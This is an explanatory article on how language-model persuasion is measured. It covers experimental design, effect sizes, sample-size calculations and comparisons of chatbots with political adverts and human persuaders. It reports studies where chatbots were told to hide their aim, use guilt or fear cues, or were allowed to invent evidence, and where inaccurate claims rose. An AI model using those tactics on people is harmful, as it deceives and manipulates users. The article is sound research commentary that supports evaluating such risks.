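# Persuasion by Language Models: How It Is Tested, Whether It Lasts, and What Conflict Research Adds

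## What it means for a language model to change someone's mind

Persuasion by language models is the use of AI-written text to change what people think or do. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Further training turns the program into a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which replies to a person's messages for as long as the person keeps writing. Whoever runs the chatbot can also give it standing instructions that the person never sees, such as to argue for a particular tax or candidate.

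Governments and AI companies test how well language models can persuade people because this ability could serve a health campaign as easily as a fraudster. Most tests are short conversations with paid volunteers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had British adults talk with a chatbot about a petition for an average of seven minutes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran similar sessions with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

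### Attitudes, beliefs and behaviour

An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, call it a "general evaluation" that can rest on beliefs, feelings, memories and people's view of their own past conduct. A belief is what a person holds to be true, and researchers usually measure it as confidence in a statement. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing, donating or voting.

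A language model can change what a person believes, how much she favours a policy, or what she does, and each can change without the others. For example, a voter's city proposes to charge drivers for entering the centre. She rates the charge at 40 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and she is 30 per cent confident that it would cut traffic. If a chatbot gives her figures from other cities, her confidence might rise to 70 while her rating stays at 40, because her objection was always that the charge would fall hardest on people with low pay. If the conversation turns to children's asthma instead, her rating might rise to 55 while her view about traffic stays the same. If she liked the charge from the start, she might learn nothing new but sign a petition for it when the chatbot asks her to.

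The same gaps appear in real data. In *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants*, an online experiment in the United States, participants who received information about immigration updated their beliefs about immigrants, but their stated policy preferences stayed broadly the same. They gave more money to a pro-immigrant charity but were no more willing to sign a petition for immigration reform. For *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) ran seven survey experiments on one belief, the size of the immigrant population. Americans overestimate it badly. Sides recalls in Good Authority, a political science site, that people in one study put the foreign-born share at 28 per cent when it was 12. Correcting people's estimates did not consistently change how they felt about immigration.

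Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Tormala and Rucker recount a study from 1934 in which American hotel and restaurant owners reported much more hostility to serving a Chinese couple than they showed when the couple arrived. A change in ratings therefore does not by itself show that anyone would act differently.

Published studies use different terms for what they measure, so it helps to check the question participants answered. Akbulut and colleagues record a "belief" from 0 to 100, but in their public policy task the number stands for support or opposition, which most psychologists would call an attitude. They usefully distinguish participants who strengthen an existing view, for example by moving from 60 to 90, from those who cross the midpoint and switch sides. Much of what researchers report as attitude change is average movement along a scale, which can happen without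 anyone switching sides. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, treats persuasion this way, as the average effect of information on support for a policy. Opponents and supporters of immigration can both move a little towards an argument and remain as far apart as they were before.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. In an experiment, the intention belongs to the researchers who write the chatbot's instructions. The definition doesn't specify how the change comes about, which is what worries many people. Persuasion in the narrower sense gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, as Simon (2026) puts it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic,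 yet*, whereas manipulation bypasses that inspection.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental biases and shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, or planting a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

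Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. One influential account equates it with hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a counterexample: guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Accurate information can still be used to manipulate, since a speaker can choose which facts to present, and a chatbot instructed to argue one side will present a selection. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

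A rating scale cannot show whether someone was persuaded by good reasons or manipulated. If a voter's support for a traffic charge rises from 40 to 52, she could have weighed a sound study, believed an invented one or felt guilty about driving. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", even in a study about manipulation.

To examine how a chatbot persuaded people, one study used a second language model to check each reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal and told not to deceive. On policy topics, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed, although the explicit instructions did make a difference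 on some measures in the finance and health tasks. Counting cues therefore does not show which part of a conversation changed people's minds. Many studies do not examine how persuasion happened at all, so the effects they report may combine the influence of good reasons and bad ones.

### How an experiment isolates the effect

People's answers to the same question can change over the course of a conversation for other reasons, such as the day's news, second thoughts or a guess about what the researchers hope to see, so a before-and-after comparison is not enough to show that the conversation changed their minds. Ideally, researchers would observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the conversation. J-PAL, a network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, likens this to time travel and presents random assignment as the achievable substitute. Researchers use a coin toss,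 or its computer equivalent, to assign people either to have the persuasive conversation (the treatment group) or not to have it (the control group). This makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured, and more closely so as the groups grow. The news and second thoughts then affect both groups alike, and the remaining difference between them is the effect of the treatment.

That effect is always relative to what the control group did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which separates the effect of the persuasive content from the effect of simply talking to a chatbot. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group received cards with one-sided written arguments, so the results measure how much more or less a chatbot moves people than the cards do.

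In a hypothetical experiment, ten voters rate a traffic charge. Five of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the other five talk with a chatbot about cooking. Afterward, all ten rate the charge again.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 (average 50) | 34, 47, 66, 70, 93 (average 62) | 14, 7, 16, 10, 13 (average 12) |
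| Control | 30, 30, 50, 70, 70 (average 50) | 35, 29, 56, 72, 78 (average 54) | 5, −1, 6, 2, 8 (average 4) |

The treatment group rose by 12 points and the control group, which talked about a non-political topic, rose by 4, so the estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. A percentage point is one point on a 0 to 100 scale. It is different from one per cent, since 62 is 8 percentage points above 54 but about 15 per cent higher. Percentage points can also measure effects on yes-or-no outcomes. If two of the five people in the treatment group sign a petition and one of the five in the control group does, the effect on signing is 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points.

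Some studies use five-point or seven-point scales, where one point is a larger share of the scale. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of answers around their average. For the ten starting ratings, the squared distances from the average of 50 add up to 3,600. Dividing by nine, one less than the number of people, gives 400, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 20. The 8-point effect is therefore 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the voters had agreed more closely at the start, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 8 points would be 0.8 standard deviations. A large standardised effect can therefore result from a large shift in opinion or from a sample of people who already held similar views.

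Ten other voters would have given a somewhat different answer. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented data, the interval based on each person's change runs from 2.8 to 13.2 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could plausibly be slight or large. If nobody had recorded the starting ratings, the interval would have run from about −24 to 40, because these voters differ far more in their opinions than in how much they moved. With 500 people in each group and the same spread in their changes, the interval based on those changes would shrink to roughly 7.6 to 8.4.

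An experiment of this kind estimates the chatbot's average effect but does not identify which people changed their minds because of it. A voter who moved by 14 points might have moved by 6 without the chatbot, or not at all.

### Reaching, accepting and lasting

For a message to influence someone outside an experiment, it must reach the person, the person must accept it, and the change must last. The first two conditions come from older research on persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire divided the process into twelve steps, which The Communication Initiative lists. They begin with exposure, attention and comprehension, and later include yielding (the change of attitude itself), remembering the new view and acting on it. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a campaign that people notice but don't understand will fail.

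In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), the political scientist John Zaller starts from a shorter chain, in which people receive a political message and then accept or reject it, and extends it to two opposing streams of messages. In his later version, set out in the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. But they may also be the hardest to persuade, because they are more likely to have the background knowledge to notice when a message clashes with their leanings, and so to resist it.

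Losses at each step multiply. Suppose the traffic-charge chatbot shifts the people who use it by 8 points on average, but only one voter in ten opens it. The average shift across the electorate is then 0.8 points, and if half of that fades before polling day, 0.4 points remain.

A survey experiment, in which paid participants hold the conversation inside a questionnaire, guarantees that they receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that almost all research on political persuasion by language models has measured acceptance among people who have already received the message. Some participants would never have opened such a chat at home, and by Zaller's reasoning they may be easier to persuade than the people a real campaign would reach. Field experiments are needed to measure how often persuasive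 content reaches users, and researchers have to contact the same people again to learn whether the change lasts.

### From written messages to conversations

In most experiments from 2023 and 2024, participants read a single argument written by a model, and researchers compared their ratings with earlier ones or with those of a control group. In Anthropic's 2024 tests, as Chen and colleagues describe them, people rated a claim such as "College athletes should not be paid salaries", read an argument by a human or a model, and rated the claim again. Researchers still use this format because it is cheap and easy to control. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also used written texts, and defined persuasiveness as the difference between a reader's position before and after reading.

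From 2024 onwards, researchers increasingly let participants reply to the model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had participants discuss conspiracy theories they believed with a model, and Salvi and colleagues had people debate GPT-4 live over several turns. Lin and colleagues later had voters in three countries hold three-round conversations with a model.

When researchers test a written message, they can show everyone in a group the same words. In a conversation, a chatbot's replies depend on what each person types, so no two participants get quite the same treatment. Researchers can still assign participants at random, but they assign them to a particular model with particular instructions, and the experiment measures the effect of that combination.

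## Setting up a survey experiment on AI persuasion

To run a survey experiment, researchers have to choose an issue, participants, a side for the model to argue, a model and its instructions, a conversation length, a control group and a set of questions. They should also settle their analysis plan before they see any data. Most of these choices can make the same chatbot look more or less persuasive. The fullest example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 policy stances. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, and the published total of 76,977 participants includes repeat visits.

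### Issue, participants and side

Testing a single issue lets researchers ask everyone the same questions and read the arguments closely, but the result may hold only for that issue. Using many issues reduces this risk but leaves few participants on each. Hackenburg and colleagues began with ten stances from polls by the firm YouGov, including lifting the two-child cap on benefits and letting police use live facial recognition. They picked stances with moderate public support so that ratings could move either way. Later they added 697 more, some from YouGov's list of topics and others drafted by GPT-4o and screened by the researchers. They call the set politically balanced, although 49 per cent of the added stances leaned towards Labour and 31 per cent towards the Conservatives. A set with many unfamiliar proposals may also produce larger effects than a famous controversy, since earlier research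 that they cite found voters easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Such panels are quick and cheap, and their members are willing to type for ten minutes, but they are not a cross-section of the country. Weighting the results to match the UK census on age, sex and education left them essentially unchanged. But weights cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, noted that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments. Researchers can also recruit to quotas instead of weighting. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans who roughly matched the census on gender,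 age and ethnicity, with an even balance of Republicans and Democrats.

The model can argue for one fixed stance whatever the participant thinks, as a campaign would, or it can always argue against the participant's view. The British experiments used fixed stances, so the model also tried to increase support among people who already agreed. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 percentage points, but it was 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. A study that recruits only opponents will therefore tend to find a larger effect for the same chatbot.

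When each person gets an argument against their own view, regression to the mean can also look like persuasion. People who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, because part of the first answer was chance. Researchers can remove this effect by scoring the control group in the same way, as movement away from each person's starting view. They also need a rule for which argument neutral participants get. Argyle and colleagues meant to assign these participants to a side at random, but a programming error gave all those in their immigration study a pro-immigration argument. They report that the error did not affect their results.

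### Model, instructions and length

A test of one model with one set of instructions is easy to interpret but soon out of date. It also leaves open whether another model or a better instruction would have been more persuasive, as the referees of Lin and colleagues' paper complained. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models and to one of eight instructions. One told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the others named a strategy such as storytelling, citing evidence or appealing to the person's moral values. Because the instructions also told the model to conceal its aim, the researchers explained the purpose to participants afterwards. In two of the experiments, they also asked participants whether the messages stayed on topic and which side they argued, since a weak model may fail to do the task.

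Researchers can fix the length of the conversation or let people stop when they like. Argyle and colleagues required exactly six turns, which gave everyone a similar amount of exposure. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants had to complete at least three exchanges. The British participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Letting people choose when to stop gives some indication of how willing they are to keep talking. But because the length isn't randomly assigned, comparing long and short conversations would mix the effect of talking longer with the effect of being more interested.

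### Control group and questions

As in the petition study, the control groups chatted about unrelated subjects, such as dogs, cats, iPhones or working from home. Such an active control is easiest to justify when the issue is AI itself, because merely using a chatbot could change participants' views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested six models on twelve topics, half of them about relations between people and chatbots, so it had a quarter of the participants chat about travel. Argyle and colleagues ran two controls, a six-turn chat about board games and a written message about them, and merged the two after finding no significant difference between them.

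When a study compares a conversation with a written message, the main comparison group is the one that gets the message. Researchers still need a group that has an unrelated chat to measure the effect of each on its own.

For the outcome, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings from 0 to 100: support for the policy, agreement that it would be a bad idea (scored in reverse) and agreement that it would have good consequences. Averaging several questions reduces noise, and the reversed item helps identify people who click at the same end of every scale. The wording should match the claim researchers want to make. Answers about the exact stance the model defended will usually shift more than answers about the wider subject. To make claims about behaviour, researchers should measure it directly. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation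 type, and those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

### Preregistration and sample size

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusions and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers who measure five outcomes can report only the one that showed an effect, without readers knowing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) provides a good example of reporting against a plan, with a table that matches every registered prediction to its result. The first prediction was that in all three conditions people would pick the promoted product more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The table lists this as only partly supported, because the rate in one condition was 22.4 per cent, too close to 20 to rule out chance. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them. Hackenburg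 and colleagues, for instance, note that they registered their analysis of model size for all models together but not for subgroups of models.

The plan should also state the number of participants. For example, researchers might randomly assign 1,000 voters, half to a chatbot that argues for a traffic charge and half to one that talks about dogs.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Standard deviation of individual changes |
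|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (500 people) | 48 | 58 | 10 | 14 |
| Control (500 people) | 50 | 51 | 1 | 11 |

The four averages give an effect of (58 − 48) − (51 − 50) = 9 percentage points. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate from the true effect. Squaring each standard deviation, dividing by the size of the group, adding the results and taking the square root gives √(14²/500 + 11²/500) = √0.634, or about 0.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7.4 to 10.6. The averages are invented, but the standard deviations are close to those implied by the standard errors in the third British experiment.

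If the researchers had asked only afterwards, they would have compared 58 with 51 and found a difference of 7 points, without knowing that the groups had started 2 points apart. The estimate would also have been less precise, as in the example with ten voters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports results that imply a standard deviation of about 27 points for ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, which gives a standard error of 1.7 and an interval from 3.7 to 10.3.

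By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). The number needed in each group is then

n = 2.8² × (sum of the two squared standard deviations) ÷ (effect to detect)².

Detecting an effect of 3 percentage points with ratings taken before and after requires n = 7.84 × (196 + 121) ÷ 9, which rounds up to 277 people per group. With ratings taken only afterwards, it requires about 1,270 per group. Halving the effect quadruples the sample, so detecting 1.5 points would take about 1,100 people per group even with both ratings. Detecting a 3-point difference between two persuasive treatments takes about 340 people per group. This is somewhat more than a comparison with a control needs, because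 people's changes vary more in treated groups than in control groups.

### What made the models more persuasive

To test whether conversation adds to persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points further. Roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The experiments also varied the models and their instructions, and the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

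| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.59 | Varies by type of model |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
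| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not reported |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025 |

The first row concerns scale, meaning how much computation went into a model's initial training. Scale was clearly related to persuasion among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. The researchers found no reliable relationship among models that companies had finished by their own methods. This finishing stage, known as post-training, can evidently matter more than scale, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points.

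The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person would be persuaded. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model, a group without much money could do the same.

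Personalisation added no more than 1 point in any version, much less than one would expect from public debate about targeted messages. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments also age, party, education and other details.

Claims presented as facts mattered more. Telling a model to use evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories, and telling it to appeal to moral values or to listen at length first worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Random assignment provides strong evidence that the instructions affected persuasion, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible, because an instruction to cite evidence may also change a model's tone and structure.

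The extra claims were less reliable. The checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims at once than the reason people were persuaded. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model that it could invent evidence, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that combined the most effective settings, the average effect was 15.9 points and 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions.

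### Why Argyle and colleagues found no gain from conversation

Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither customising a message nor holding a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view, in one of four ways: a generic message, a message customised to the person's background and opinions, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for change. Most of these shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the interview was often the least effective.

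The two studies hardly disagree on customisation. Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, and the British gain of 0.43 is far below that.

Studies disagree about whether conversation persuades more than a written message, and small effects may explain part of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. If a written message has an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the same proportional advantage would add only 1 to 2 points, which is around the limit of what the American experiments could detect.

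The content of the conversations probably matters more. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they designed their treatments to present similar arguments in different formats and checked the similarity with text analysis. They barred the interviewing chatbot from introducing any new arguments. The British chatbots had no such limit and could keep adding claims for nine minutes, far more than fit into 200 words. If people are persuaded mainly by information, the American design deliberately removed the main advantage of a conversation.

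The outcome questions also differed. American participants answered seven-point questions about border spending, immigration levels and business visas, regardless of which arguments GPT-4 had chosen, while British participants rated the exact stance the model had defended. This could help explain why all the American effects were smaller, including those of written messages. The choice of side cannot explain the smaller effects, since arguing against people's views should have made them larger. The control group is also an unlikely cause, because both teams used unrelated topics and a direct comparison of conversation with message does not involve the control group.

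No experiment has varied all these features together, so the explanation is still partly a guess. The British result is good evidence that an unrestricted conversation persuades more than a short message. The American result suggests that taking turns adds little when the arguments stay the same.

### Common faults and their remedies

Participants may work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that prompt this. A control chat on an unrelated topic does not remove the problem, because only the treatment group sees which way the chatbot argues. One warning sign is that many participants can name the hypothesis at the end. Another is that treated participants give more flattering answers about themselves on questions the treatment had no reason to affect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025)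 tested for this second sign by checking whether participants also reported more voting and protesting, and found that they did not.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists the usual precautions: a broad but truthful description of the study, only one version of the treatment per person, and a final question about the study's purpose. It also cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results. Evidence from chatbots also suggests that participants do not simply try to please researchers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, participants who learned that the chatbot meant to persuade them moved 6.8 points less than the others. People eager to please would have moved more, unless they took the warning as a hint to resist.

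Asking the same question before and after greatly reduces the number of participants needed, as the sample sizes of 277 and 1,270 show, but the first answer can influence the second. Some people stick to their first answer to appear consistent, which hides persuasion. Others realise that the researchers are looking for a change and report one. The British participants also wrote out their reasons before the conversation, which may have hardened their views. Researchers can check for this problem by skipping the first question for a random part of the sample and seeing whether the effect differs. They can also ask it days earlier, among questions on other subjects. Argyle and colleagues asked both questions in one session and cited recent methodological research in support.

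On a 100-point scale, a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. This ceiling effect shows up as a cluster of answers at the end of the scale and as small effects among supporters. It helps to choose issues with moderate support and to report results by starting position. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper also asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, since a move from 100 to 98 is a very small concession.

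Inattentive participants usually pull the estimate towards zero, because they ignore the argument. Researchers can spot them by contradictory answers to reversed questions or by text that makes no sense. In the British experiments, people first had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model rejected incoherent answers. This test catches careless people but not chatbots, which can easily write a coherent answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stops participants from pasting in a chatbot's answer but doesn't stop a program that types.

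Checks that screen out participants should come before random assignment, because removing people afterwards can leave groups that are no longer alike. Drop-out can have the same effect. In the second British experiment, 4.9 per cent of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left before the final questions, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If the chatbot had annoyed the people who left, the remaining sample would make it look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

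Even a well-run experiment can mislead if it tests only one issue. The motivational interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration but did change attitudes to classroom politics, so a team that ran only one of the two studies would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. The remedy is to sample many issues and let the effect vary between them in the analysis. With only a few issues, this gives a wider confidence interval than treating every participant as a separate test, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty in a claim about issues in general.

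## Judging the size of an effect: adverts, human persuaders and real actions

The chatbots in the large British experiments moved people by 9.4 points on average. That number alone is not enough for a campaign manager to choose between paying for chatbots and paying for adverts, or for a regulator to judge whether the models have overtaken human persuaders. It also depends on the issues and questions that researchers choose. Testing another treatment on the same participants with the same questions makes the difference easier to interpret, because those choices affect both results. Researchers have mostly compared chatbots with campaign adverts and human persuaders. Some have also checked whether people do anything differently afterwards.

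### Political adverts

Political adverts are a low standard of comparison because their average effects are small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. They ran 59 experiments with the same design, week after week, to see whether the effects varied with circumstances, and the average effects were small throughout. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects eight numbers in the paper but none of its conclusions, so exact figures are best checked against it. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

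In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians, using chatbots that backed Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and with 2,118 Poles, using chatbots that backed Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

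| Election | Gap between the two chatbots' groups (pp) | Movement by direction (pp) | Accuracy gap between the sides (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Trump voters 3.9 towards Harris; Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump | 22.5 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Everyone: 4.6 towards Carney or 5.2 towards Poilievre | 4.7 |
| Poland | 9.9 | Everyone: 5.2 towards either candidate | 6.3 |

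The candidate experiments had no neutral control group, so the first column shows how far apart people ended up after talking to opposing chatbots, which combines the effects of both. Researchers usually compare an advert with no political message, so the Canadian and Polish figures need to be roughly halved before they can be compared with the effect of an advert.

The best-known comparison has a similar problem because it uses the American voters who moved most. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that Trump voters shifted by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of adverts from the 2016 and 2020 elections. If the two chatbots contributed equally to the overall American gap, each moved the average participant by about 1.5 points, which by the same measure is about one and a half times an advert's effect. The advert figures also come from different people,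 in different years, who answered different questions.

The American effects may be smaller because people had already made up their minds. One referee of the draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump inspires especially strong opinions. A fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation. In it, 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters have heard years of argument. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure were 14.8 points more supportive afterwards than opponents in a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. But only 99 people were strong opponents, and the confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

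In all three countries, the chatbots that backed the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. The researchers had another AI model with web access score each statement from 0 to 100, and a politically balanced panel of about 800 people broadly agreed with its scores on a sample of 80. Twelve other models also made less accurate claims for Trump than for Harris when the researchers had them write opening replies. But the scores measure more than factual accuracy. The checking model gave 0 to one passage praising Harris's openness and ethics, partly on the grounds that it was subjective and one-sided. Lower accuracy did not obviously make the right-leaning chatbots less persuasive in Canada or Poland, where both sides moved people about equally.

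A better test puts the advert and the chatbot in the same experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in August 2025, on a proposal to let illegal immigrants qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to a conversation with one of four models, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5.

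The researchers planned the same comparison for a $15 minimum wage, with the chatbots and the advert arguing against it, but a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. They instead used an advert result from an earlier study, reweighted to resemble the new participants, so this comparison is weaker. In November 2025 they tested newer models, with no advert for comparison, and had each model argue against the participant's existing view.

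| Experiment | Treatment | Immigration (pp) | Minimum wage (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| | Campaign advert | 13.5 | 5.9 (from the earlier study) |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

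Claude models came first every time, and Grok came last in all but one column. The differences between models ranked next to each other are less certain. On the minimum wage in November, each estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 6-point gap between Claude and Grok is clear, but the 2-point gap between Claude and GPT-5 could be chance. The November estimates for immigration are far less precise because the effects differed so much depending on whether the models argued for or against the proposal.

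These percentages look much larger than those from the British experiments, partly because of the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted any agreement as support and everything else, including a neutral answer, as no support, so someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted as a new supporter. The advert's 13.5-point effect is also far larger than adverts achieve in a real campaign, because participants had to watch it and then immediately answered a question about the policy it promoted. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advert's is a more reliable guide than either number. It was 1.5 on immigration and about 2.3 on the minimum wage.

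Even the ratio compares effects that took unequal amounts of attention to produce. A typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, while the video advert lasted less than a minute. A campaign that has to pay for attention by the minute might still prefer the advert.

### Human persuaders

Research up to mid-2025 suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings have a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the transparency study, the interval runs from about 1.3 points in favour of humans to 2.5 in favour of the models.

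That average combines very different comparisons. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 per cent of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with none newer because the search for studies ended in May 2025. When the researchers analysed all the study features together, they found that models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few to support such an analysis.

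In an earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders with a financial incentive tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, although its influence weakened over repeated interactions and the humans' did not.

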